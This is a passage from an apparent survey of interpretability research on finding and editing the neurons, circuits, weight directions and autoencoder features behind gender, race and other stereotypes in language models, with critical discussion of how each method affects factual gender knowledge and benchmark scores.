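The analogy is still useful, because most claims about bias heads rest on necessity or decodability. Decodability doesn't guarantee necessity, since D'Souza found that ablating the numbers a stereotype probe relied on barely changed the model's preferences. Vig and Chintam moved information between sentences, but the sentences differed by only a word or two. A stricter test would copy a head's output from "The nurse said that" into a differently worded sentence about an engineer. If the head carries the stereotype, this should make "she" more likely, and more so than copying from a sentence about a carpenter. Copying from a sentence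 about a mother would show whether the head handles stereotypes in particular or gender in general.

A head could fail this test and still contribute to the stereotype. In one of Quirke's control experiments, a vector known to carry a task raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt asked for something else. A head that carries a stereotype could likewise have no effect if the new sentence already contains strong evidence about the person's gender, or if the head works only together with other heads.

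## Finding and switching off the feed-forward neurons involved

Attention heads can move a gender association from "nurse" to the end of a sentence, but another part of the model may have to produce it first. Earlier tracing experiments found large effects in the feed-forward layers at the occupation word, so some researchers have searched those layers for the individual neurons involved.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

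*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) gave these researchers a reason to expect that single neurons store associations. It points out that a feed-forward layer has almost the same form as a lookup table:

output = Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ, with mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the running vector, kᵢ and vᵢ are the two weight vectors of neuron i, and f is the nonlinear function. The paper calls kᵢ a key and vᵢ a value, and conjectures that each key matches a pattern in the input and its value represents the words likely to follow that pattern. If so, a single neuron could hold a stereotype.

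According to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the running vector has numbers. For the smallest GPT-2, that means searching 3,072 neurons per layer, or 36,864 in total.

*Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) describes a promising candidate in layer 19, a neuron whose value vector most favours the names of professions. Its activation was 3.39 after "A woman works as a" and 0.14 after "A man works as a". The paper presents this as proof that the neuron contains gender bias. But a neuron that raised the scores of all professions equally would not make "nurse" more likely relative to "engineer", however strongly it responded to "woman". A better test measures how the neuron changes the relative probability of two answers.

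### Integrated gap gradients

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Neurons*, introduced such a test for BERT and RoBERTa. They gave the models sentences such as "The gender of this lonely person is ___" and compared the probabilities of two groups, d₁ and d₂, such as "female" and "male". Their method, integrated gap gradients (IG²), raises one neuron from zero to its real value w̄ and adds up the resulting changes in the gap between the two probabilities:

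IG² = w̄ ∫₀¹ (∂|P(d₁) − P(d₂)| / ∂w) dα, with the slope taken at w = αw̄

In practice, IG² averages the slope over 20 evenly spaced steps and multiplies it by w̄, the neuron's real value. If that value is 2 and the average slope is 0.05, the neuron's score is 0.10. Adding up the slope gives the total change, so this neuron widens the gap by 0.10, for example from 0.20 to 0.30. When only one neuron changes, IG² therefore approximates the effect of ablating that neuron alone. The slope at the real value could miss this effect if the gap had already levelled off.

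Liu and colleagues set to zero every neuron whose score was at least 20% of the highest. In BERT, this switched off an average of about one neuron for gender and 15 for ethnicity. The StereoSet stereotype score fell from 56.93 to 52.78 in BERT and from 62.46 to 57.43 in RoBERTa, while the language modelling score fell by less than a point. When they instead switched off all neurons that mattered for predicting either group, RoBERTa's language modelling score fell from 91.70 to 30.61, which shows why they selected neurons by their effect on the gap between groups. However, StereoSet's unrelated options are easy to reject, so the language modelling score can stay high even when a model has lost knowledge.

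Most of the neurons were in the last three of the 12 layers, and the last layer held 55.7% of them in BERT and 36.4% in RoBERTa. Liu and colleagues then examined FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on text altered to reduce stereotypes. It had about as many of these neurons as RoBERTa, but 26.0% of them were in the first two layers, compared with 2.9% in RoBERTa. Liu and colleagues speculate that the altered text made the model fairer by moving the neurons away from the output.

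The number of neurons is weak evidence for this, because the threshold depends on the highest score. Neurons with scores of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05 would give a count of two, and so would neurons with scores ten times smaller. FairBERTa could therefore have the same count as RoBERTa even if its neurons had much less influence. For a given pair of groups and type of adjective, different sentence templates mostly identified the same neurons, but changing the pair or the type of adjective identified almost entirely different ones.

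### Three models and four languages

Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, adapted IG² to three newer instruction-tuned models. The study covered English, Chinese, German and Filipino, and seven kinds of bias: gender, sexual orientation, religion, age, nationality, disability and socioeconomic status.

To find the neurons, they turned CrowS-Pairs sentences into prompts with a blank, such as "___ are always too sensitive about things". They measured the probability of the stereotyped answer ("Women") minus that of the other answer ("Men"). Unlike Liu and colleagues, they kept the sign of this difference, so a high score means a neuron pushes towards the stereotype and not merely towards one of the groups. They silenced the 500 neurons with the highest scores, which made up between 0.1% and 0.15% of each model's neurons.

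They compared IG² with a method that looks for neurons active in only one kind of biased text. It calculates how often a neuron is active for each kind of text, scales these shares to add up to 1, and computes their entropy:

entropy = −Σ p log p

The method selects neurons that are often active in biased text and have low entropy, meaning that their activity is concentrated in few kinds of text. Entropy is 0 for a neuron active in only one kind of text and 1.39 for one equally active in four. Because the unbiased sentences came from Wikipedia and the biased ones from CrowS-Pairs, the method could also select neurons that respond to the difference in writing style.

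The researchers tested the edited models on BBQ scenes that leave the answer open, where "unknown" is correct. The bias score is

s = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of stereotyped answers among those that name a person − 1)

A model that answers "unknown" 40% of the time and chooses the stereotyped person in 75% of its other answers scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The last two columns of the table give accuracy on general-knowledge questions in the four languages, before and after silencing the IG² neurons.

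| Model | Bias: original | entropy neurons off | IG² neurons off | Knowledge: original | IG² neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

IG² reduced the bias score by 22% to 85%, compared with 1% to 20% for the entropy method. The largest reduction came with the largest loss of ability. On the four-option knowledge questions, where guessing would score 25%, Llama lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. Some of its apparent improvement in bias may come from this damage to its ability to answer questions, because a model that picks one of BBQ's three answers at random gets a bias score of 0, the same as a perfectly fair model. Gamboa and colleagues advise care in altering these neurons.

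The bias scores also cover only the 150 stereotypes that were strongest in each original model, with more weight on the strongest. Because these cases were chosen for being extreme, their scores would probably fall somewhat after almost any change to the model. Switching off 500 random neurons would help to separate this effect from that of IG². The entropy method is a partial comparison, and its much smaller reductions suggest that the choice of neurons matters.

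The results varied by language. In Llama, the score fell from 0.62 to 0.12 in Chinese and from 0.34 to 0.00 in Filipino. In OLMo, it fell from 0.41 to 0.18 in Filipino but only from 0.55 to 0.52 in German. Silencing the entropy neurons even raised Llama's German score, from 0.21 to 0.30.

### Shared neurons and deep layers

Gamboa and colleagues also selected 500 neurons separately for each language. The overlap between two languages ranged from 6.6%, for Chinese and Filipino in OLMo, to 30.6%, for English and Chinese in Llama. The researchers conclude that the neurons for different languages are largely distinct, and that models encode bias more similarly in languages with plenty of training text.

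Even the smallest overlap, 33 neurons between the Chinese and Filipino sets, is far above chance. Two random sets of 500 neurons from OLMo would share about one. The amount of training text might explain Filipino's low overlap, but so might the prompts, which covered only gender and sexual orientation in Filipino and all seven kinds of bias in the other languages.

The neurons for different kinds of bias overlapped more than those for different languages did, by 11.4% to 80.8%. Gamboa and colleagues suggest that gender, nationality and socioeconomic status play a central role, because their neurons had some of the highest average overlaps. But in Gemma, gender had the lowest average of all seven kinds. High overlap could also mean that some of these neurons help fill any blank with a group's name, whatever bias the sentence expresses.

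Most of the neurons were in the deepest layers, with a large peak in the last two of Llama's 32. Llama's neurons for disability were an exception, with more of them in layers 1, 2, 7, 8 and 11. In OLMo, the distribution hardly changed across eight checkpoints from post-training. Gamboa and colleagues infer that the model largely acquires this pattern in pre-training, though a neuron can stay in the same layer while its influence on the answer changes.

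### Fixing the final vector

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, found IG² much less useful on Llama models. It left the StereoSet gender score of Llama 3.1 8B unchanged at 77.34. It lowered the score of Llama 3.2 3B from 82.40 to 44.71, but also reduced the language modelling score from 97.66 to 66.41. Gamboa and colleagues found a large reduction on BBQ, so the result depends on the test and the details of the procedure as well as on the scoring formula.

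Lin and colleagues instead edit the final vector, just before the model scores the next word. They call its entries neurons, although these are numbers in the running vector and not feed-forward neurons. They rank the entries in two ways, both of which raise an entry from zero to its real value as IG² does:

- The forward method starts from a stereotyped word, such as "nurturing", and asks the model for the person's group. It adds up the change in 1/H, where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the groups. For two equally likely groups, 1/H is 1.44; for probabilities of 90% and 10%, it is 3.08.
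- The backward method starts from the group and asks for a stereotyped word. It adds up the change in the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the word probabilities differ between groups.

The researchers then fix the highest-ranked 10% to 40% of the entries at a constant between −2 and 2. For Llama 3.1 8B, 10% is about 410 of the vector's 4,096 entries. The gap in the table is the percentage of stereotyped choices minus the percentage of anti-stereotyped choices on a fill-in version of WinoBias. Each random column uses the same settings as the method to its left.

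| Model | Original | Forward | Random entries | Backward | Random entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.26 | 5.06 | 25.65 | 1.02 | 19.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.42 | 18.68 | 53.59 | 3.04 | 56.57 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.47 | 17.93 | 33.28 | 12.38 | 23.84 |

Both methods clearly beat random selection. But in Llama 3.2, fixing random entries removed more than a third of the gap, so some of the improvement in that model comes from disturbing the vector, regardless of which entries are fixed.

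On BBQ, the backward method raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on ambiguous scenes from 54.5% to 74.5%, but lowered its accuracy on scenes with a clear answer from 91.2% to 89.0%. Stronger settings reduced performance much more. Fixing 40% of the entries at −2 with the forward method lowered the StereoSet gender score to 46.15, but reduced the language modelling score from 100 to 71.09.

Lin and colleagues chose separate settings for each kind of bias. They say they chose the settings on half of the StereoSet items and tested them on the other half, except for religion, which had too few items to split. But the scores in their search tables for Llama 3.1 match the final results exactly, so the reported improvements may partly reflect choosing the best of 20 settings on the same items used for testing.

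They chose the last layer because scores in the first were usually more than a hundred times smaller. For gender in Llama 3.1, the forward score was about 17,000 times smaller. But a small score did not always mean a small effect. For nationality in Llama 3.2, the backward method lowered the StereoSet score from 66.31 to 57.36 when applied to the first layer, but only to 62.93 when applied to the last.

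### Projecting the feed-forward weights

Edits to activations must be applied every time the model runs, while edits to the weights are permanent. In *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023) developed a weight edit called DAMA for Meta's first LLaMA models.

They began by locating the relevant layers. They added noise to the occupation word in a sentence, then restored the original output of one feed-forward layer at one word position. To separate stereotypes from factual gender, they fitted a line to the results for many occupations:

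P(he) − P(she) = aₛ × stereotype rating + a_f × factual rating + b

The ratings run from −1 for female to 1 for male. "Lifeguard", for example, has a stereotype rating of 0.6 and a factual rating of 0. Restoring the output had the clearest effects in layers 0 to 5 at the occupation word and layers 18 to 25 at the last word. The researchers focused on the later layers because they seemed to carry less factual information about gender.

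DAMA edits layers 21 to 29 of the 32 in the 7-billion-parameter model. For each layer, it first calculates which outputs would make the model predict "he", "she" or "they". It then finds the 256 directions in the layer's actual outputs that correlate most strongly with these, and removes them from the output weights W:

W′ = (I − P)W

Here P is the projection onto the 256 directions. The edited layer's output has no component along them for any input, and the model stays the same size.

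On occupations not used for the edit, a_s fell from 0.235 to −0.005 and b from 0.072 to −0.006. For "lifeguard", this cut the fitted advantage of "he" over "she" from 21 percentage points to about −1. However, a_f also fell sharply, from 0.320 to 0.038. The effect on other tests was smaller. The accuracy gap on WinoBias fell from 40.3 to 31.5 points, and the StereoSet score from 71.9 to 69.3.

Perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 26.1 to 28.9, while scores on four question-answering tests changed by at most one point. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights, a common alternative, raised perplexity to 51.1. The trade-off was worse in the largest model (65 billion parameters), where aₛ fell only from 0.249 to 0.185 and accuracy on two sets of science questions dropped by 4.0 and 6.2 points.

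DAMA does not edit the last layers. The tracing experiment suggested that they counteract the bias, and extending the edit to the final two layers made both bias and perplexity worse. In other models, however, Liu and colleagues and Gamboa and colleagues found that many of the neurons that increase bias are in the last layers.

### Neurons that everything depends on

In *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) showed how a search for biased neurons can go badly wrong. They studied the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with prompts such as "The nurse is a" and "The guard is a", and found two kinds of neuron that scored highly.

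The first kind, called gender neurons, respond to the occupation. One feed-forward neuron in layer 20 makes words such as "herself" and "mother" more likely when its activation is positive and less likely when it is negative. Its activation was 1.09 for "nurse" and −0.03 for "guard". Other gender neurons were in layers 11 and 14, and an attention head in layer 18 carried the information to the end of the sentence.

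The second kind, general neurons, are in the first layers and respond to the marker that opens every text. No word comes before this marker, so their activations there are the same in every text and cannot encode anything about a later word such as "nurse". Two of them, in layer 2, still ranked among the ten most important neurons for gender bias across 1,000 sentences. Setting both to zero reduced accuracy on a reading test from 63.5% to 31.5% and on arithmetic from 51.9% to 7.5%. The edited model answered "3+5=" with 1 because the activation of a later neuron that favours "eight" had dropped from 3.79 to 0.48.

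Yu and Ananiadou select neurons in stages. They first collect 150 candidates: 50 feed-forward neurons and 50 attention neurons that directly raise the score of the gendered word, and 50 earlier feed-forward neurons that activate the attention neurons. They exclude candidates that act at the opening marker. They then switch off the remaining candidates one at a time, measure the effect on gender bias and arithmetic, and set the weights of the best 50 to zero.

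This preserved LLaMA's reading and arithmetic scores, but the gains in fairness were modest. The StereoSet iCAT score rose from 58.5 to 61.6, and the gender difference on Winogender fell from 0.95 to 0.81. In Llama 2 7B, the iCAT score did not change. Fine-tuning LLaMA on sentences with reversed stereotypes reduced bias more (iCAT 65.3, gender difference 0.63) but lowered reading accuracy by 8 points.

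Switching off the 50 neurons with the largest activations cut the Winogender difference from 1.16 to 0.13 in Vicuna, a chatbot based on LLaMA. But accuracy on science questions also fell, from 73.2% to 22.8%. The smaller Winogender difference was therefore misleading, because the model had mostly lost the ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

### Comparing two opposite models

A single neuron combines hundreds or thousands of weights. In *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes*, Lutz, Strohmaier and colleagues (2024) searched for the individual weights involved in stereotyping. They trained two copies of BERT on the same Wikipedia sentences, but swapped gendered words so that one copy saw only stereotyped associations and the other only the reverse. On a WEAT test of science, arts and gender, the stereotyped copy had an effect size of 0.93 and the reversed copy −0.75.

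They then repeatedly removed the smallest weights from each copy and retrained it. This produced reduced networks that performed within 5% of the full ones and largely kept their biases. The researchers selected weights that survived in only one copy, or those that survived in both but differed most in value. To edit the selected weights θ, they move them towards the values θ′ in the other copy:

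new θ = θ + α(θ′ − θ)

Setting α to 1 gives the edited copy the other copy's values, and setting it to 0.5 moves it halfway there. An α above 1 moves it past those values, and a negative α moves it away from them. The researchers also tried deleting the selected weights.

The method can select weights anywhere in the network, including attention, so researchers don't have to choose a layer in advance. When they removed whole attention heads instead, they found no difference between the two copies, perhaps because heads are too coarse a unit. Lutz and colleagues report that editing less than 0.5% of the weights was enough to control the measured bias while the model kept working. In a model with 110 million weights, that is fewer than 550,000, or roughly the number in 360 of BERT's feed-forward neurons.

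The selected weights separate two biases that the researchers deliberately trained into BERT, so stereotypes from ordinary pre-training could depend on other weights. The two copies also differed much less on StereoSet (61.03 and 58.86), because the benchmark tests many associations that the extra training did not reverse.

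## Separating stereotypes from correct knowledge of gender

A useful edit should remove a model's association between nurses and women but keep the one between mothers and women. DAMA, the weight edit for LLaMA models, removed nearly all of the stereotype effect in the 7-billion-parameter version, but also most of the effect of factual gender. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) explains why that loss matters. A chatbot should keep using the pronouns a user has asked for, and a model needs information about gender to answer "Who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize?" A system that translates "the doctor" into German has to choose between "der Arzt" and "die Ärztin".

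*DiFair* (2023) introduced a test for this kind of damage, using sentences with and without clues to a person's gender. It found that debiasing methods made models fairer but damaged their factual gender information. Whether an edit can avoid this depends partly on whether the model uses the same components to link "nurse" to women as it does to link "mother" to women.

### Scoring connections to find a circuit

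Researchers can answer that question by finding a circuit for each task and comparing the two. They treat the model as a network whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward layers. An edge runs from one node to a later node that reads the first node's output from the residual stream.

Automated circuit discovery tests edges one at a time by replacing each edge's value with its value from a corrupted prompt, such as "The man said that". This is slow, since Llama 2 7B has about 1.6 million edges. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of all edges from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation. For each edge, it multiplies the change in the sending node's output by how sensitive the prediction is to the receiving node's input.

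That sensitivity can be misleading when it comes from a single point, as with the neuron scores of Liu and colleagues. A refined version, EAP-IG, therefore averages it over m points between the corrupted and the original prompt:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂zᵥ

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of the sending node u on the original and the corrupted prompt, z and z′ are the embeddings of the two prompts, and L measures the model's performance on the task.

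Veloso and Schütze used EAP-IG with five points. They added edges 10,000 at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, until the circuit was faithful, meaning it recovered at least 80% of the model's original performance with all other edges ablated.

They compared circuits in two ways. Intersection over union divides the number of shared edges by the number that occur in either circuit. Two circuits of 100 edges with 60 in common score 60 / 140, or 43%. Cross-task faithfulness measures how much of the model's performance on one task can be recovered using the circuit for another.

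### Overlapping circuits

Veloso and Schütze used 6,992 of the 91,490 prompts in their benchmark, GKnow. The prompts combine different kinds of clue (such as a name, a factual noun or a stereotyped noun) with different kinds of answer. The main comparisons cover prompts where the answer is a pronoun and prompts where it is an explicit gender, such as "female". The table compares the circuits for factual nouns with those for stereotyped terms in Llama 3.1 8B and the first OLMo 7B.

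| Model and answer | Shared nodes | Shared edges | Stereotype circuit on factual prompts | Factual circuit on stereotyped prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gender | 84% | 42% | 83% | 71% |
| Llama, pronoun | 66% | 46% | 87% | 75% |
| OLMo, gender | 77% | 39% | 84% | 70% |
| OLMo, pronoun | 78% | 42% | 98% | 91% |

Veloso and Schütze conclude that factual and stereotypical gender are severely entangled. Shared edges are better evidence for this than shared nodes, because a model of this size has only about a thousand nodes, and two circuits with tens of thousands of edges each will share many nodes by chance. Two random circuits that each contained 7% of the edges would share less than 4% of them by this measure.

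Cross-task faithfulness is harder to interpret because a large enough circuit will do well on many tasks, whether or not they have anything special in common. In Llama, the circuit for gender stereotypes recovered 100% of performance on prompts with a pronoun as the clue, such as "She identifies as", although it and the pronoun circuit shared only 8% of their edges. The pronoun circuit recovered just 42% of performance on the stereotype prompts. This pattern would arise if the stereotype circuit were much larger and contained most of the pronoun circuit.

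The choice of corrupted prompts may also increase the overlap. Veloso and Schütze replaced female subjects with a male word and male subjects with "woman", for both factual and stereotyped terms. The effects therefore partly reflect the factual gender of the replacement word, as in the experiments of Vig and colleagues. A neutral replacement, such as "person", would better separate stereotypes from factual gender.

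### Switching off fifty neurons

Veloso and Schütze also looked for individual feed-forward neurons, using integrated gradients on prompts about the gender of a stereotyped term. They set the top 10 or 50 neurons to zero, as someone trying to debias the model might do. The table gives the probabilities of three possible answers before and after setting 50 neurons to zero. The neutral answer is "they" or "person".

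| Prompts | Expected gender | Opposite gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stereotyped | 67.7% → 47.0% | 28.9% → 23.8% | 3.4% → 29.2% |
| Llama, factual | 91.5% → 79.9% | 7.2% → 12.4% | 1.3% → 7.8% |
| OLMo, stereotyped | 63.7% → 56.3% | 26.6% → 31.1% | 9.7% → 12.6% |
| OLMo, factual | 90.1% → 82.8% | 8.0% → 13.5% | 2.0% → 3.7% |

In both Llama and OLMo, the edit weakened the model's knowledge that a mother is a woman more than its assumption that a nurse is one, as measured by the ratio of the expected gender's probability to the opposite gender's. In Llama, this ratio halved on factual prompts, from 12.8 to 6.5, but fell only from 2.3 to 2.0 on stereotyped ones. The expected answer did lose more probability on stereotyped prompts than on factual ones, but all the probability it lost on stereotyped prompts went to the neutral word, and the opposite gender lost probability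 too.

Shifting to a neutral word can be an improvement, since "The nurse said that they" is a reasonable start to a sentence. But nearly half of GKnow's pronoun templates end in "isn't" or "doesn't", after which "they" is ungrammatical. Another test suggests damage to grammar too. After Veloso and Schütze switched off five neurons in OLMo, the number of personal pronouns among its ten most likely next words for stereotyped prompts fell from 308 to 130, while base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344.

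Most of this would look like progress on a benchmark that tests only for bias. On stereotyped GKnow prompts, the gap between the probabilities of male and female answers in Llama fell from 21.8 to 7.4 points. On the DiFair sentences without gender clues, it fell from 6.5 to 2.2. The problem appears only in the sentences with clues, where the gap should have stayed large but fell from 45.6 to 15.3. On StereoSet, the stereotyped option became slightly less probable and the anti-stereotyped one slightly more probable, although neither change was significant. StereoSet has no items that test whether the model still treats "mother" as female.

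Switching off random neurons had no significant effect, so the selected ones matter for gender. To test whether some affect only stereotypes, Veloso and Schütze took the top 50 neurons that appeared only in the stereotyped set. Switching these off in Llama left the expected answer at 68.0% on stereotyped prompts and 91.8% on factual ones, almost unchanged. Neurons shared between sets had the large effect.

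Some of these neurons have an obvious function, such as one in layer 29 of OLMo that favours "she" and "her" over "he" and "his". It ranks among the most important neurons for choosing pronouns after names, factual nouns and stereotyped terms. Such a neuron works close to the output, where it makes little difference why the model is about to write "she". Switching it off will weaken both factual and stereotyped predictions, even if the model handled them separately in earlier layers.

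Setting neurons to their average activation instead of zero did not reliably help. It caused less damage in Llama, where the expected answer on factual prompts fell only to 88.2%, but much more in OLMo, where it fell to 57.5%. Veloso and Schütze advise against relying on neuron ablation alone for debiasing.

### Circuits shared with other language tasks

Bias circuits may also overlap with abilities unrelated to gender. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) studied this in two sizes of GPT-2 and in Llama 2 in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*.

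They used edge attribution patching to study nationality and gender bias. For nationality, they gave the models sentences such as "Afghan people are so" and measured whether the continuations were positive or negative. For gender, they used sentences about 320 professions, such as "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded". In the corrupted prompts, they replaced the profession with "broadcaster", the word that gave the most gender-neutral predictions. This avoids comparing a stereotyped word with a factual one. But they scored edges only by their effect on the total probability of male words, so an edge that helps the model write any pronoun could also rank highly.

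The circuits for gender and nationality hardly overlapped. Chandna and colleagues describe bias as highly localised, although in Llama 2 the layers with many important edges were 0 to 11 and 30 to 31, nearly half the model. Adding "As expected" to the start of a nationality sentence changed most of the important edges. Further training on Shakespeare also changed most of them but left the bias itself unchanged. Fine-tuning a model might therefore make a list of edges to remove out of date.

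To reduce bias, Chandna and colleagues replaced the values on the top edges with those from a corrupted version of the input. They did this for 400 edges in the smallest GPT-2, 1,000 in GPT-2 Large and 3,000 in Llama 2. They then tested the models on judging whether sentences are acceptable English and on finding names in text. In the smallest GPT-2, replacing the values in one of the nationality circuits reduced bias by 36% but lowered performance on the two tasks by 23% and 20%. In Llama 2, doing the same to the gender circuits reduced bias by 25% to 29% and performance by 4% to 7%. In GPT-2 Large, gender bias fell by at most 3%, while performance on the acceptability task fell by up to 10%.

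Corrupting one nationality circuit in Llama 2 reduced bias by 35% with almost no effect on either task, so the damage is avoidable in at least some cases. Its cause is also uncertain. For the acceptability task, the corrupted input replaced every noun with "XYZ", and sending values from that input through any few thousand edges might harm a model. Repeating the test with random edges would show how much of the loss is specific to the bias circuits.

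### Names and professions in Gemma

Shan and Mueller reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025). They asked Google's open model Gemma 2 9B to label lists of eight words as male or female, or with one of four races. Some lists contained names, which had correct labels, and others contained professions, for which any consistent preference is a stereotype. An ideal edit would make the labels for professions more even without changing the labels for names.

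They edited sparse autoencoder features, which are directions that a second network finds in the residual stream. They set 100 features per layer to zero, chosen by one of two methods. One method, attribution, selects the features with the largest estimated effect on the model's answer. The other, correlation, selects features whose activity rises or falls with a demographic label, whether or not they affect the answer.

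To measure bias, they compared the share P(c) of each label c for a profession with a reference share R(c):

KL = Σ P(c) log( P(c) / R(c) )

For gender and race, the reference is an even split. The table shows the results for features found on the name lists.

| Features switched off | Gender: name accuracy | Gender: profession bias | Race: name accuracy | Race: profession bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
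| None | 87.3% | 0.686 | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Chosen by attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Chosen by correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 | 95.2% | 1.125 |

Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes and recognition of demographic groups have independent mechanisms. For race, attribution reduced bias by a third with a small loss of accuracy. The gender result is much weaker than it looks from the 6% reduction, because three of the 41 professions account for nearly all of it. The model labelled each profession about eight times, and the scores for most professions did not change. Those for "cook", "CEO" and "supervisor" fell by 0.59, 0.54 and 0.54. With logarithms to base 2, changing a single answer in a set of seven or eight identical ones shifts the score by these amounts. An edit with so little effect on stereotypes would be unlikely to do much harm to the recognition of names.

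The features in the table are also odd evidence that names and professions use separate mechanisms, because Shan and Mueller found them on the name task. If the mechanisms were separate, the features that matter most for names should have little effect on professions. Accuracy on names survived the removal of these features, which suggests that the model has other ways to recognise a name.

Neither method of choosing features worked on every task. When the model assigned levels of education to professions, with US workforce figures as the reference, turning off the features chosen by correlation reduced the bias score by 31%, but turning off those chosen by attribution raised it by 75%. With the attribution features off, the model gave every teacher a bachelor's degree, whereas it had previously given a quarter of them a master's.

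The results also depended on the prompt. When the model had to write the label before the word instead of after it, every edit for race substantially lowered accuracy on names and increased bias. Many of the top features responded to code, dates or technical language. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model uses formal language as a stand-in for competence, but these features might instead help it follow the strict list format. Switching off the attribution features for gender and professions raised the perplexity of the output by 70.5%, which supports the second explanation.

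Better evidence comes from the 720 pronoun sentences in Winogender. In 240 of them, the pronoun goes against the majority gender of the occupation. Turning off the features chosen by attribution raised accuracy on these from 69.6% to 79.6%, while accuracy on the other 480 stayed at about 83%. The model apparently relied less on the stereotype without losing its ability to resolve pronouns. However, turning off features chosen by correlation raised accuracy on the 240 sentences almost as much, to 78.6%, so it is unclear how much the choice of features mattered.

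### Protecting factual gender during an edit

Other methods explicitly try to preserve factual gender information. In 2022, Limisiewicz and Mareček proposed a method that uses probes to find and remove stereotypical signals while keeping factual ones. 2DAMA, the method in *Dual Debiasing*, changes the feed-forward weights, as DAMA does, but uses LEACE to choose which directions to remove.

Limisiewicz and colleagues start from a theorem. If stereotypical and factual gender are independent once the model's vectors are known, and lie in perpendicular directions, then removing everything that correlates with stereotypical gender leaves factual gender unchanged. They acknowledge that real models are unlikely to meet these conditions. In practice, they measure how strongly each direction varies with stereotyped professions and with 13 factual pairs such as "king" and "queen". They keep a direction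 if its link to stereotypes, relative to its link to factual gender, is below a chosen threshold.

In Llama 2 13B, factual gender was concentrated in a few directions, while stereotypes were spread over many, which should make the two easier to separate. With a low threshold, the method kept 12 to 22 of the relevant directions in each edited layer and removed several hundred. This erased about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes, but also 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender.

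The next table shows the percentage by which editing reduced the effect of each kind of gender on the models' pronoun predictions. The unprotected version also uses LEACE but keeps no directions.

| Model | Unprotected: stereotype | Unprotected: factual | Protected: stereotype | Protected: factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −50% | −45% | −45% | −40% |
| Llama 2 13B | −60% | −51% | −51% | −36% |
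| Llama 3 8B | −68% | −53% | −47% | −37% |

Protection preserved more factual gender information in all three models, but it preserved more of the stereotype too. A weaker edit without protection might have had a similar effect, especially in Llama 3. The trade-off looks better on WinoBias, where both versions reduced the accuracy gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences by nearly the same amount. In Llama 3, for example, the gap fell from 36.8 points to 18.8 without protection and to 18.7 with it.

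The clearest evidence for protection comes from translation. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited ALMA-R, a translation model based on Llama 2, and tested whether it gave occupation words the correct gender in German and Czech. In German, the unprotected edit reduced the stereotype gap from 30.5 to 20.5 points but increased the gap between male and female accuracy from 3.7 to 10.0. With protection, the stereotype gap fell to 22.6 and the accuracy gap was 3.3. In Czech, the unprotected edit increased the accuracy gap from 2.1 to 17.7 points. With protection it rose to 14.6, or to 7.2 with a higher threshold that kept more directions.

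These gains are consistent with the failure of neuron ablation in GKnow, because setting a neuron to zero removes everything it contributes, while a projection can remove some directions in a layer's output and keep others. The protected edit still lost more than a third of the factual effect in every model, so it reduced the entanglement but did not eliminate it.

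## Editing demographic directions and features in large models

2DAMA removes directions from a model's weights. Another method, steering, changes the residual stream while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Many steering studies go beyond pronouns to examine decisions about job applicants, patients and borrowers.

### Three ways to edit a direction

To find a direction for race, a researcher writes pairs of prompts that are identical except for a cue such as a name. One copy of a CV might belong to Tamika Williams and the other to Todd Baker. The researcher runs all the prompts through the model and averages the vectors h at one layer, separately for each group. The two averages are r₁ and r₂. As with "she" minus "he", subtracting one from the other largely cancels what the prompts share:

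u = (r₁ − r₂) / |r₁ − r₂|

There are three common ways to use this direction:

- Adding it, with a chosen strength c: h′ = h + c u
- Deleting it, as in each round of INLP: h′ = h − (h · u) u
- Affine editing, which moves every input to the midpoint b between the two groups: h′ = h − (h · u − b) u, with b = ½ (r₁ · u + r₂ · u)

Suppose the group averages are (8, 3) and (4, 3). Then u is (1, 0) and b is 6. Two equally qualified applicants, one from each group, have the vectors (9, 5) and (3, 5).

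| Edit | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| None | (9, 5) | (3, 5) |
| Adding, with c = 2 | (11, 5) | (5, 5) |
| Deleting | (0, 5) | (0, 5) |
| Affine editing | (6, 5) | (6, 5) |

Adding moves both applicants by the same amount, so the difference between them remains. The other two edits make the applicants identical, but deleting moves both to 0, which can damage the model for the same reason that setting an attention head to zero can.

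### Hiring decisions with realistic prompts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested how models screen job applicants. They varied the names and pronouns on 111 real information technology CVs and asked the models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

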